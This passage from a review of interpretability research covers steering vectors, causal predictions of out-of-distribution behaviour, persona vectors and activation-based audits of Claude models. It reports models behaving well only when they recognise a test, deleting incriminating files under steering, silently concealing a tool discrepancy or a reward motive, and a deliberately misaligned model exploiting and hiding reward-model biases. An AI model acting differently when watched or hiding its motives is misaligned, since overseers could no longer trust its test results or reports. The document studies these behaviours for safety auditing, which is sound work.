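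Hewitt trained his vectors to behave like this, so the experiment doesn't show that vectors made from averages usually do. He replies that he sees no reason to think averages are more natural, and that vectors found by gradient descent steer better. His result does show that a vector making the text sad doesn't imply that its direction is the model's representation of sadness. Testing vectors at several strengths and in combination would detect the examples he gives.

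Changing a model's behaviour is better evidence for an account of its mechanism when that account predicts a specific result that rival accounts do not. Merullo and colleagues predicted how attention heads they had not modified would respond. Replacing Texas with California inside Claude 3.5 Haiku produced "Sacramento", whereas simply damaging the model would have produced some other word or none. A higher score on the target behaviour is weaker evidence because it is much easier to get by accident.

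Failure to control a model's behaviour also doesn't prove that the account of the mechanism is wrong, because the model may produce the answer by another route. Such a route can remain even when an intervention appears to succeed. Shone and Dunlap examined models that developers had trained to forget hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity, and found that most of the methods they tested seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. The models scored lower on questions about the subject, as intended, but the scores could not establish whether the knowledge was gone.

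## Predicting behaviour on new kinds of input

Anyone who deploys a model needs to know how it will behave, without intervention, on untested inputs. An account of its internal mechanism might help if the model still uses that mechanism on those inputs. Most experiments so far can't show whether it does, because they changed activations on prompts much like the ones used to find the mechanism. A smaller group of studies tests forecasts on out-of-distribution inputs, which differ in kind from those used to find a mechanism or fit a predictor.

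### Checking whether the model still computes a variable

*Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct test of whether understanding how a network reaches correct answers on familiar prompts helps to predict when it will be right on unfamiliar ones. The researchers took a causal model of each task from earlier research and used Distributed Alignment Search to find where the network represents the causal model's variables on familiar prompts. They then checked whether the network still computed those variables on new prompts. They reasoned that if a network usually answers by a systematic procedure, an answer it reaches without that procedure is more likely to be wrong.

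Their main method, counterfactual simulation, moves a variable from the new prompt into familiar ones. It uses k verified prompts, which the model has already answered correctly. The researcher reruns each of these with the variable's coordinates taken from the run on the new prompt, and counts how often the answer is the one the causal model predicts:

score = (match₁ + match₂ + … + matchₖ) / k

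Each match is 1 if that verified prompt gives the predicted answer after the swap, and 0 if it doesn't.

In the recipient-naming task, the variable is whether the recipient's name comes first or second. Suppose a new prompt uses Chinese names and the model answers with the one that comes first. If the coordinates from that run clearly mean "first", each verified prompt should now produce whichever of its own names comes first. If 19 out of 20 do, the score is 0.95 and the original answer is probably right. If only 11 do, the score is 0.55, which suggests that the model reached its answer in some other way.

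The verified prompts differ in their background activations, meaning everything outside the variable's coordinates. Averaging over them estimates how likely the answer is given the variable alone:

P(answer | variable) = average over backgrounds of P(answer | variable, background)

When a causal model has several variables, each one needs its own check. For the price task, Huang and colleagues checked the lower-bound and upper-bound comparisons separately.

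Counterfactual simulation needs k extra runs for every new prompt. Value probing takes less computation. It trains a linear classifier on verified prompts to read the variable's value from its coordinates. The score for a new prompt is the classifier's highest probability, so if the classifier gives "first" 98% and "second" 2%, the score is 0.98. Huang and colleagues expected low scores for activations that lie between the usual values or far from all of them. With only two values, however, a linear classifier becomes more confident as a point moves away from its boundary, so it can give a high score to an activation unlike any in its training data.

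### Ten changes to five tasks

Huang and colleagues tested these methods mainly on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. They used five tasks and made two changes to each that left the correct procedure the same but made the model less accurate.

| Task | Variable | Changes, with accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Judge whether a price is within bounds | The two comparisons | Another currency (96% to 91%), typos (96% to 80%) |
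| Name the recipient | Position of the name | Chinese names (98% to 83%), new wording (98% to 71%) |
| Name a city's country | The country | Template in Japanese (90% to 86%), different examples (90% to 78%) |
| Answer multiple-choice exam questions | Position of the chosen option | New option labels (65% to 60%), a misleading extra option (65% to 55%) |
| Obey an instruction not to discuss Harry Potter | Whether to refuse | Longer passages (97% to 96%), new wording (97% to 92%) |

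For comparison, they used the model's confidence (the probability it gave its own answer) and linear probes trained to separate right answers from wrong ones. They scored every method by AUC-ROC, here the chance that the method ranks a random right answer above a random wrong one.

Counterfactual simulation performed best on eight of the ten changes and raised the average AUC-ROC by 13.84% over earlier methods. The table shows five of the changes, with the best version of each method.

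| Change | Counterfactual simulation | Confidence | Probe at the last prompt token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese names | 0.997 | 0.767 | 0.607 |
| Another currency | 0.856 | 0.631 | 0.627 |
| City template in Japanese | 0.939 | 0.908 | 0.808 |
| Misleading extra option | 0.810 | 0.770 | 0.694 |
| New wording of the Harry Potter question | 0.772 | 0.739 | 0.648 |

Some of these leads are much more reliable than others. In the last row, the score for counterfactual simulation had a standard deviation of 0.056 across three samples of the data, larger than its lead of 0.033.

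Another experiment on the city task varied the size of the change. The prompt gave two example cities from one country and asked for the country of a third city elsewhere. With examples from Vietnam, the model's accuracy fell by one percentage point, and confidence predicted its errors as well as counterfactual simulation did (0.933 and 0.932). With examples from Suriname, accuracy fell from 90% to 72%, and confidence scored 0.739, while counterfactual simulation still scored 0.931.

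One can test whether a feature's causal role matters by comparing the same kind of probe at different places in the network. With Chinese names, a probe on the position variable scored 0.806, compared with 0.607 for one at the last prompt token. Probes worked in many places on familiar prompts. Few of them still worked on new prompts, and those few were largely in places where interventions changed the model's answer. Causal experiments therefore helped to identify which probes would keep working when the input changed.

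### Limits of these forecasts

Much of the advantage disappears on familiar inputs. For ordinary multiple-choice questions, counterfactual simulation scored 0.785 and confidence scored 0.810. The questions range from abstract algebra to international law, and the causal model covers only how the network selects an option, not what it knows about the subject. To use the method, researchers also need at least a partial causal model and must find where the network represents the model's variables.

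The comparison with confidence may also be uneven on the name task. Huang and colleagues say the expected position can come from either the new prompt or the model's answer. Someone who reads the position from the prompt already knows the right answer and could compare it directly with the model's. Predictions from confidence don't use the right answer, and Huang and colleagues don't give separate scores for the two options.

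Every test set also had equal numbers of right and wrong answers, which is rare in practice. Suppose a predictor catches 80% of wrong answers and wrongly flags 20% of right ones, and the model is wrong 4% of the time. Out of 1,000 answers, the predictor would flag 32 wrong ones and 192 right ones, so only one flag in seven would be correct.

The method predicts only whether an answer is right, and it has to run the model on the new prompt first. A company could use it to hold back doubtful answers, but not to find out before release which kinds of prompt will cause problems.

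Finally, a model can represent a variable and still give the wrong answer. On familiar prompts, locations in the network with higher interchange intervention accuracy generally predicted correctness better, but this did not hold as that accuracy approached 100%. Some early layers had strong causal effects but predicted errors poorly. Huang and colleagues think the model easily computes the variable in those layers whether or not its final answer is right.

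### Arithmetic in digits and in words

De Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026) found a similar asymmetry in arithmetic. In *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, they gave 13 open models the same sums in digits and in English, Spanish and Italian words. Median accuracy was 87.4% in digits, 36.4% in English, 17.9% in Spanish and 6.8% in Italian.

For each format, they used a gradient approximation to patching to score how much each neuron made the model favour its answer to a problem such as 44 + 22 over its answer to 44 − 22. They used the model's own answers, right or wrong, so the scores didn't depend on knowing the correct ones. The 1% of neurons with the highest scores formed the circuit for that format. They then measured how much each verbal circuit overlapped with the one for digits:

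overlap = neurons in both circuits / neurons in either circuit

The average overlap was 0.145 for English, 0.078 for Spanish and 0.069 for Italian, and accuracy fell in the same order. Two circuits of 1,000 neurons each with an overlap of 0.145 share about 250 neurons, whereas two random sets would share about 10. Models with a larger overlap tended to be more accurate in English (a correlation of 0.75) and Spanish (0.58). The correlation in Italian was 0.47, which is not statistically significant with 13 models.

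The digit circuit's contribution to an answer also helped predict whether the model would solve an individual problem, though it predicted failure more reliably than success. The answer was almost always wrong when the circuit contributed little. A large contribution made a right answer more likely, but the model still often failed.

The model's uncertainty about the next token, a much simpler measure, predicted correctness as well as the circuit's contribution did, or better. In Llama-3.1-8B, the circuit's contribution explained 11.0% of the variation in correctness in English, and uncertainty explained 11.9%. In Spanish the figures were 5.3% and 20.4%, and in Italian 6.0% and 11.1%. The circuit still added some information in all three languages, but anyone who only wanted to flag wrong answers would measure uncertainty first, since it doesn't require finding a circuit.

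Uncertainty is also the baseline that other methods need to beat on harder mathematics. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) sets up a competition to predict whether a model that solves an olympiad problem will still succeed when the problem is varied, for example with different numbers. Entrants may examine the model's internals. Trials with an 8-billion-parameter model tested two methods that do not rely on an account of how the model solves the problem. A probe on the activations was right 58% of the time and a classifier based on uncertainty 69%, compared with 50% for guessing.

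### Prompts designed to defeat the name circuit

A circuit can also suggest which untested prompts will cause errors. The name circuit in GPT-2 small detects the repeated name and avoids it, so Wang and colleagues wrote prompts in which both names are repeated. They added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the one in which John gives the milk. The model gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one on 23.4% of these prompts, compared with 0.7% of the original ones.

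When the extra sentence mentioned John instead of Mary, the model preferred the wrong name only 0.4% of the time, so the extra sentence alone did not cause the errors. This control makes the experiment good evidence that the weakness found using the circuit is real. However, a model that simply discarded every repeated name would have discarded both names and should have been wrong about half the time. Wang and colleagues also concede that someone could have found these prompts without the circuit.

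*Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues, 2024) examines how the circuit itself behaves on such prompts. It uses versions in which the recipient, Mary, appears two or three times and John still appears twice. If the circuit suppresses the most repeated name, the model should answer "John" when Mary appears three times. The table shows the average logit difference in favour of Mary.

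| Mentions of Mary | Full model | Original circuit alone | Circuit as a share of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 3.484 | 3.119 | 0.895 |
| Two | 2.118 | 2.722 | 1.285 |
| Three | 1.227 | 3.174 | 2.586 |

Contrary to the simple rule, the full model still favoured Mary, though less strongly. The circuit alone performed far better than the full model.

Nainani and colleagues traced this to the test that isolates the circuit by averaging out all other connections. On the original prompts, only John's second mention matters for detecting a repetition, so the circuit includes the connections from that position and leaves out those from Mary's later mentions. On the new prompts, the isolated circuit therefore detects John's repetition but not Mary's. It always suppresses John, which happens to be correct, so someone who looked only at its answers would conclude that the circuit generalises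 extremely well.

They then searched for new circuits on the altered prompts. The new circuits used the same 26 heads and all 110 of the original connections, plus ten connections for each additional mention of Mary, and kept about 77% of the full model's logit difference. The components therefore carried over almost completely, but the simple rule that researchers had used to describe them did not. The order of the names also mattered, because one early head attends mostly to whichever name comes first.

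### Circuits on reworded sentences

Other circuits reported in 2026 also apply better to some kinds of input than to others. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) traced a separate circuit for each name prompt in GPT-2 small and a small Pythia model, and found that the circuits fell into groups by prompt format. A circuit averaged over several formats may therefore not describe any of them exactly.

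*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) reports broader success with a circuit that makes verbs agree with their subjects. Activations taken from one sentence template controlled the verb in another about as well as activations from the same template did. The circuit also handled new verbs and most changes to the sentence, but it failed when the researchers added an adverb just before the verb. English grammar requires the same agreement with or without the adverb, so knowing the task would not have been enough to predict this failure.

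Small drops in a circuit's performance can also be due to chance. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compares the faithfulness of a circuit found on one kind of prompt with that of a circuit found directly on the new kind. It counts a transfer as failed only if the old circuit falls short by more than resampling the 200 test prompts could plausibly explain, which was typically about 5.6 percentage points.

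### Forecasting from familiar inputs alone

Huang and colleagues had to examine the model's activations on each new prompt. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) attempted the harder task of predicting behaviour on new inputs using only activations on familiar ones.

They trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of parentheses. Two rules fitted all the training data:

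- **Counting:** a string is valid if it has as many opening as closing parentheses.
- **Nesting:** a string is valid if the counts are equal and no closing parenthesis comes before its partner.

The string `(())` satisfies both rules and `(()))` satisfies neither. The string `)(` satisfies only the counting rule, and the training data contained no strings of that kind. All the models classified at least 99% of familiar strings correctly, but on strings like `)(` some followed the counting rule and others followed the nesting rule.

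The nesting rule depends on whether closing parentheses outnumber opening ones at any point in the string. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues looked for attention heads that, on familiar strings, distinguished such points from the rest. Models with these heads usually followed the nesting rule on the new strings. Knowing whether a model had these heads also improved predictions beyond what its training settings alone allowed.

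Ablation showed that some of the heads suppressed the rule they predicted instead of implementing it. In a second experiment, on 79 models that turn English statements into questions, a similar attention pattern predicted which rule a model would follow, but ablating it didn't change the models' behaviour on new sentences. A head can therefore be a reliable sign of a behaviour without producing it, just as a barometer can predict a storm without causing it.

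This seems to conflict with Huang and colleagues' finding that causal features make the best predictors, but that study compared answers from one model, whereas Li, Kaufmann and colleagues compared many models with similar training. Across such models, a head may indicate what a model has learned even if the model's output doesn't depend on it. Establishing that the indicator is reliable requires many models, which the developer of one large model is unlikely to have.

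A few of the models followed neither rule. On the new strings, they looked only at whether the first parenthesis was opening or closing. They could not have used this rule on familiar strings, because it gets half of the invalid ones wrong. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues suspect that it came from a mechanism the models learned early in training and later suppressed only on familiar data. An experimenter who studied only that data could easily have dismissed the mechanism as irrelevant. Ablation on familiar strings would also have been a poor guide, because the effect of removing a head there correlated only weakly with the effect on new strings.

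### How models retrieve paired items

A more detailed causal model can predict the probabilities of several possible answers, not just whether the answer is right. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, built one for questions about lists such as "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie". Earlier experiments, mostly with short lists, suggested that language models find the answer by its position. Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested nine models on longer lists, typically of 20 groups. Position explained the answers well near the beginning and end of the list, but in the middle it accounted for only about 20% of the answers after an intervention.

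They found two further mechanisms, which they separated using carefully matched prompts. In their example, the base prompt pairs Ann with ale, Joe with jam, Pete with pie and Tim with tea, then asks what Tim loves. The source prompt pairs Joe with ale, Ann with pie, Pete with jam and Tim with tea, then asks what Ann loves. The researchers copy the activations at the last token, just before the model retrieves the answer, from the source run into the base run. The new answer depends on what those activations carry:

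| What the activations carry | Answer to the base prompt |
|---|---|
| The position of the pair (second) | Jam |
| The person in the question (Ann) | Ale |
| A pointer to the answer (pie) | Pie |

The pointer is not the answer itself. When the source answer was a word missing from the base prompt, such as "cod", copying the activations did not make the model say "cod". Copying them one layer later, after the model had retrieved the answer, made the model say it.

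All three mechanisms affect the model's answer at once, so the causal model adds up their contributions to the score of each item i:

score(i) = position weight × bell curve(i) + person weight, if i is that person's item + pointer weight, if the pointer leads to i

The bell curve is centred on the position that the activations indicate, and is wider when that position is in the middle of the list. Suppose the curve adds 2.0 to item 10, 1.2 to items 9 and 11, and almost nothing to item 4. If the person mentioned in the question is linked to item 4 with a weight of 3.0, item 4 scores highest, but items 9 to 11 remain plausible mistakes.

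To fit the weights, Gur-Arieh and colleagues ran 150 interventions for each of the 8,000 possible combinations of three positions in a list of 20. They fitted the model on 70% of the combinations and tested it on others. Its predictions scored 0.95 on a scale where 1 means identical probability distributions. A model that used position alone scored 0.44. This was worse than the 0.50 for giving every item the same probability, because the position-only model put all its probability on one item.

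The score of 0.95 is for averages over many interventions in a 2-billion-parameter model, with the same sentence template used for fitting and testing. Adding filler sentences between the pairs was a better test of new input. The pattern changed little at first, even with ten times as much text. But at about 10,000 tokens of filler, the person in the question had less influence, and the position signal almost disappeared for the first half of the list, apart from the first group. The three mechanisms were still useful for describing the model's behaviour, but weights fitted to short lists would presumably have predicted its behaviour on long ones poorly.

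### Models that predict interventions on themselves

Running every possible intervention takes a lot of compute, so Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, trained language models to predict the results. In one experiment, a copy of Qwen3-8B received a factual prompt, a location in the original model and the activation to insert there. It had to predict whether the original model's answer would change and, if so, to what.

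The trained copy was completely right 64.0% of the time, compared with 54.1% for Llama-3.1-8B trained to make the same predictions about Qwen, and 5.0% for Qwen without this training. The trained copy's lead was larger when the models had to predict how removing a hint from a multiple-choice question would affect the answer. On that task it scored 83.4%, Llama 58.1% and untrained Qwen 8.9%.

Li, Guo and colleagues attribute the advantage to privileged access, meaning that a model can use its own internals to describe itself better than another model can. In a related experiment on describing what activations represent, models did better when their own activations resembled the target model's. The advantage may therefore come from a shared internal format, without anything like human introspection. Training had also changed the trained copy's weights, so it was describing the original model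 rather than itself.

Llama-3.1-8B learned to describe individual features from a sparse autoencoder. It then had some success describing whole activations, a new kind of input that combines many features. Its descriptions predicted where those activations would be strong with a correlation of about 0.50, compared with 0.39 for reusing the description of the most similar training feature.

For a single patch, however, running the experiment is more useful than predicting its result. Anyone with the model's weights can get the exact answer from one forward pass, whereas the trained copy was wrong in over a third of cases. Its predictions could help researchers choose which of many experiments to run. Li, Guo and colleagues say that self-descriptions need to be checked by experiment when the stakes are high.

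### Forecasting what training data will do

Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) describes a method for predicting, before training, how training data will change a model's character. A persona vector is a steering vector, computed as a difference of averages, for a trait such as sycophancy (insincere flattery). How strongly a prompt activates the vector helps predict whether the reply will show the trait.

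The researchers forecast the effect of training by scoring possible training examples on how strongly they activated each vector. They tested the forecasts on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of a million real conversations with language models. They selected high-scoring, low-scoring and random examples from it, and trained models on each group. High-scoring examples increased evil, sycophantic or hallucinating behaviour more than random ones did, and low-scoring examples typically had the reverse effect.

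This pattern remained after another language model removed examples that openly showed the trait. Some of the remaining high-scoring examples looked harmless, so the forecast provided information that reading the data had missed. For instance, requests for romantic role play activated the sycophancy vector, and replies to vague questions encouraged hallucination.

It was also a genuine forecast, since the researchers scored the examples before training and then tested the resulting model. But comparing the highest- and lowest-scoring examples is an easy test. Ranking these extremes correctly doesn't show how far an ordinary mixed dataset will shift the model, which a developer using one would want to know.

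The vectors seem to capture part of how the trait develops. When Anthropic's researchers added a persona vector during training on harmful data, the model acquired less of the trait, with little or no loss on a general knowledge test. They attribute this to the vector supplying the change that training would otherwise have made to the weights. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that vectors taken from early in a model's training still steered the finished chat model. So a direction can remain useful through much further training, though it may become a better or worse predictor.

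### When a mechanism should carry over

We should expect a mechanism to carry over if the new inputs preserve whatever it depends on, but we often can't tell from familiar inputs what that is. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, give the example of a translation model trained on texts in which every doctor is male and every man is a doctor. A neuron that makes the model choose a masculine word might respond to "doctor" or to "male". Interventions on familiar sentences could confirm the neuron's effect without showing which of the two it responds to, so we would need to test it on a sentence about a female doctor.

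For several of the mechanisms above, two properties always occurred together in the original inputs. In the original name prompts, exactly one name was repeated, so nobody could tell what the circuit would do with two repeated names. In short lists, almost every position is near an end, so retrieval by position looked more general than it was. In the training strings of parentheses, counting the parentheses and checking their nesting always gave the same answer. In each case, researchers learned more by separating the two properties than by adding more examples of the original kind.

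The tools for describing a mechanism can also depend on the data used to find them. Lee and colleagues cite a case in which a refusal feature identified on chat conversations did not generalise to ordinary web text. One response is to keep only the parts of a mechanism that appear consistently. *Certified Circuits* (2026) does this for image classifiers by leaving out components that it cannot reliably assign to the circuit. When the researchers repeated the search on altered image collections, the resulting circuits generally matched the originals better than a standard method's circuits did. The exception was ImageNet-O, a collection of images unlike the classifier's usual categories, where the match varied widely from class to class.

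*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) points out that high predictive accuracy does not establish that there is a mechanism someone could manipulate. The attention heads that predicted the nesting rule while working against it are an example. A forecast can also fail even when the account of the mechanism is right, if another part of the network takes over on the new input.

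The choice of new inputs also limits these tests. Huang and colleagues selected changes that lowered accuracy but left the correct procedure intact, and most of the other studies used short prompts with a single right answer. None tried to predict how a model would act over a long task with many acceptable outcomes. Persona vectors come closest to open-ended behaviour, but the method can measure a trait only after someone has named it. A harmful tendency that nobody had named would have no vector, so the method would not flag the training data that encouraged it.

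## Reports from audits of production models

When a company releases a model, it has to judge how the model will act over long, open-ended tasks, and some companies now examine activations to help them do this. Most of the public evidence comes from Anthropic, which publishes a system card, a long report of safety tests, with each new model. These are case reports, not controlled studies. The company chooses the model, the tests and the cases to publish, and there is no known correct answer to check the findings against.

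### Suppressing signs of a test in Claude Sonnet 4.5

On several of Anthropic's tests in 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 never misbehaved, but its responses often included remarks that the situation looked like a test. If it behaved well only because it recognised the tests, its scores would poorly predict its behaviour in ordinary use. Fortune (2025) reported that Apollo Research, an outside organisation that also tested the model, could not rule out that recognising the tests partly explained the model's low rates of deception.

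Anthropic's researchers therefore asked what the model would have done on the same prompts if it had not represented them as tests. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes how they tried to find out by steering. Some of the steering vectors were sparse autoencoder features, including one for fake or suspicious content. Four others were differences between the activations at the end of paired prompts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario". The researchers steered the model away from the "test" or "fiction" side.

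The main experiment used 100 artificial scenarios that gave the model a chance to do something unethical, such as deleting evidence against itself. Every vector made the model mention tests less often. Some also led to misaligned actions, in at most 8–9% of scenarios and, for most vectors, in 1–5% or none. The table compares this experiment with two others.

| Scenarios | Replies that mention a test, unsteered | Misaligned actions, unsteered | Misaligned actions, steered |
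|---|---|---|---|
| Chances to act unethically (100 prompts) | Over 80% | 0% | Up to 8–9% |
| Sabotage of research (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | Up to a few percent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

In one scenario, the model works for a company that has been leaking confidential techniques to students, and a gap in the logging would let it delete the incriminating files unnoticed. Without steering, the model refused and didn't mention a test, but with steering it did its routine work and then deleted the files. The model took the most likely token at every step in both runs, so random sampling can't explain the difference. Anthropic takes the result as suggestive evidence that the unsteered model had recognised a test without mentioning it, and that this recognition contributed to the refusal.

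As a control, the researchers steered with ten random features from the same autoencoder, scaled to the same length as the chosen ones. The random features reduced mentions of tests by less and never produced a misaligned action, so the length of the steering vectors alone doesn't explain the result. This control applies only to the feature vectors, because the vectors made from pairs of prompts varied in length.

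It also doesn't establish what the chosen vectors represent. A vector might combine "this is a test" with "behave ethically", in which case suppressing it would directly make the model less ethical. Anthropic considers this unlikely because the pairs of prompts don't refer to good or bad behaviour, but can't rule it out. The steered model also deleted the files without reasoning aloud about it, which is unusual when the unsteered model misbehaves, so steering may simply have made the model reason less well.

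The 8–9% figure is the highest result from several vectors, at a strength the researchers had tuned to produce the largest visible effects without garbling the text, so it does not estimate how often the model would misbehave outside tests. Anthropic points out that it is still below the older Claude Sonnet 4's rate of about 11%, but with 100 scenarios a gap that small could easily be chance. The comparison on research sabotage is more reassuring, because Sonnet 4 misbehaved over 40% of the time in that test.

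A version of Sonnet 4.5 saved partway through training was more sensitive to the same steering, and with some vectors it misbehaved more than Sonnet 4. Anthropic concludes that some of the improvement during training came from the model recognising tests and that the rest did not.

The researchers also tried steering in 50 longer scenarios in which another model played the user and simulated the environment. In one, the model was asked to run a mine whose run-off was poisoning nearby villages. The unsteered model declined to take part because the scenario looked like a test. When the researchers suppressed the feature for fake or suspicious content, the model kept production at its maximum. Across the scenarios, steering increased bad behaviour mostly by making the model go along with harmful instructions, and the model did not start pursuing harmful goals of its own.

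Steering shows that these vectors can change behaviour, but they might not normally affect it. To check, the researchers took ten unsteered replies by the earlier version of the model to each of the 100 prompts, and measured how active four of the features had been. Among replies that didn't mention a test, the features predicted which were misaligned better than chance, but only weakly, so they explain little of the ordinary variation in behaviour. Anthropic does not know the mechanism, and notes that it need not involve strategic deception, since recognising a test might just remind the model of its ethical principles.

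Anthropic has since repeated the suppression experiment on Claude Sonnet 5. In mid-2026, it reported that the model's internal representations largely distinguish tests from real use, though this has so far had only modest effects on its behaviour.

### Turning activations into text

Auditors could suppress recognition of tests in Sonnet 4.5 because they already suspected it. In May 2026, researchers at Anthropic published a method that doesn't need a suspicion to start from. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of a model to translate its activations into text and back:

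1. Record the activation h at one token, in a middle or late layer, and rescale it to length 1.
2. Insert h into a fixed prompt, in place of a word, and have one copy of the model (the verbaliser) write a description of it.
3. Give only the description to the other copy (the reconstructor), which stops at the layer h came from and outputs a rebuilt activation, ĥ.
4. Adjust both copies to make the squared distance between h and ĥ smaller.

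The reconstructor can learn by ordinary gradient descent. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, in which a description earns a higher reward the closer the rebuilt activation is to the original. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measure success by

share explained = 1 − (average squared error) / (average squared distance of h from the mean activation)

If activations have an average squared distance of 0.5 from their mean and an autoencoder reconstructs them with an average squared error of 0.15, the share of variance explained is 0.7. An autoencoder that always output the mean would score 0. The autoencoders in the paper reach 0.6–0.8.

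This score does not reward descriptions for being true, or even readable. The two networks could therefore develop a private code, and in some early runs the text did become garbled while the score kept rising. To prevent this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first train both networks on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of the text leading up to each activation. This alone explains 0.3–0.4, and it gives the verbaliser a readable style that mostly survives later training. To check for a private code, they paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The reconstructor did only slightly worse, so it seems to rely mostly on the words' ordinary meaning.

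### The audit of Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used the method before releasing Claude Opus 4.6. An early version of the model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. In the five conversations the researchers examined, the other language appeared in the descriptions long before the model switched to it. When the researchers changed one user's mention of vodka to champagne, the model still answered in Russian. They suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with an untranslated answer, and then found such examples. This is strong corroboration because it comes from outside the model. Retraining without those examples would show whether they had caused the behaviour.

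In another case, the correct answer to a calculation was 491, but the researchers rigged the model's calculation tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before using the tool. An attribution graph, the kind of diagram used for the Dallas prompt, supported this, because a feature for numbers ending in 91 outweighed one for numbers ending in 92. Some descriptions also mentioned deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues infer that the model registered the discrepancy at that point and had not planned to deceive. Someone who read only the description at that token might have reached a more alarming conclusion.

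### Editing a description to test it

A description can also be tested by intervention. The researcher changes some words, has the reconstructor turn both versions into activations, and steers with the difference:

v = rebuilt activation from the edited text − rebuilt activation from the original text

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first tried this on the couplet about the carrot and the starving rabbit. At the line break, they changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description. When the steering was strong enough, Opus 4.6 stopped ending the poem with "rabbit" and most often ended it with "mouse" or "house". The steering worked only about half the time, and some of the lines were odd. Replacing the activation with the one rebuilt from the edited text had no effect. Since the edited text contains the word "mouse", the steering vector may simply promote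 that word wherever it is added.

A second experiment avoids this problem. The user asks for a random odd number, but the system prompt contains a formula that rewards even ones. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, although the reward appeared in the descriptions. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description of one token in the system prompt and steered at that token alone. The model then gave odd numbers more often than when steered with a random vector, and every answer was still a number.

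The edit doesn't name the answer it produces, so it is better evidence than the mouse example. However, Opus 4.6 always gives odd numbers when the formula is absent, so a vector that merely blurred the information about the reward would have the same effect as one that turned it into a penalty. To distinguish the two, one could change the description to say that multiples of five are rewarded and check whether the model then chose them. The behaviour also depends on small details of the prompt, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could not reproduce it through the public version of the model.

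### Recognition of tests that the model doesn't mention

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also used the descriptions to estimate how often Opus 4.6 recognises a test without mentioning it. For each conversation, they described the activations at 50 random tokens of the model's replies, and counted the conversation if a grading model judged that any description referred to a test. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the grading model 97% of the time.

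By this measure, the rate was above 5% on 10 of 16 sets of tests, and on seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test. For comparison, the method flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding conversations, both about designing tests. The researchers treat this 4% as roughly the level of noise, but with only 50 conversations the true level could be over 10%. The grader also checks 50 descriptions per conversation, so if it wrongly flagged one description in a thousand, it would wrongly flag about 5% of conversations.

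The measure generally moved as expected. It was higher on tests than in real use, and it tended to fall when another model rewrote the test prompts to look more realistic. It also rose when the researchers steered towards recognition of tests and fell when they steered away from it. The steering result may show only that the verbaliser can read a direction that the researchers had just added. On some well-known benchmarks, the descriptions named the benchmark, so the method may partly be detecting a familiar format rather than suspicion about being watched.

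Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the measure only to compare sets of conditions. On a test of whether the model would resort to blackmail, the measure was lower than the share of replies that openly mentioned a test, partly because it samples only 50 tokens from a long reply.

### Finding a planted motive

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran a test with a known answer on a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that researchers had deliberately misaligned. It was trained on documents about an invented Oxford study that listed 52 biases in reward models, the networks that score a model's answers during training. One bias was a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of these biases and to hide this.

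An AI agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to investigate this model and find the root cause of its behaviour. Agents with a natural language autoencoder could find it without access to the training data. Typically, an agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, then found a description that referred to known biases of reward models. Agents with a sparse autoencoder found features for individual habits, such as chocolate in recipes. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably improve success, whether or not agents had the training data. When agents could search only the texts that contained the invented study, plain search worked well and the natural language autoencoder's descriptions did not improve the results. The descriptions also didn't help agents find many more of the individual habits.

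The verbaliser began as a copy of the misaligned model, so its own weights already encoded information about the Oxford study. A description that names the study may come partly from those weights and not from the activation. This matters little for finding the root cause, but it weakens the claim that the activation contained the idea. Giving the same verbaliser activations from an ordinary model would help to settle this. The choice of layer evidently matters too, since autoencoders trained at a later layer produced descriptions that mentioned particular habits but not reward models. The researchers chose the earlier layer because previous work had found a relevant feature there, but an auditor of a new model would not have this information.

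### When the descriptions are wrong

The main objection to the method is that the verbaliser is itself a language model, so its descriptions may include things the original model never computed. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the verbaliser could infer more than the activation contains, and that they can't tell which part of an activation led to which part of a description.

Their own measurements partly support the objection. The descriptions make false statements about the input text at a substantial rate, which further training did not reduce. Most of the errors are related to the text's real subject. For a passage about Korean historical records, for example, one description named a chronicle that the passage doesn't mention. Statements about a text's general theme were right more often than statements about specific details, and statements that recurred at several nearby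 tokens were more likely to be true. On average, deleting a true statement made the rebuilt activation less accurate than deleting a false one did, but this effect was too noisy to show whether any single statement was true.

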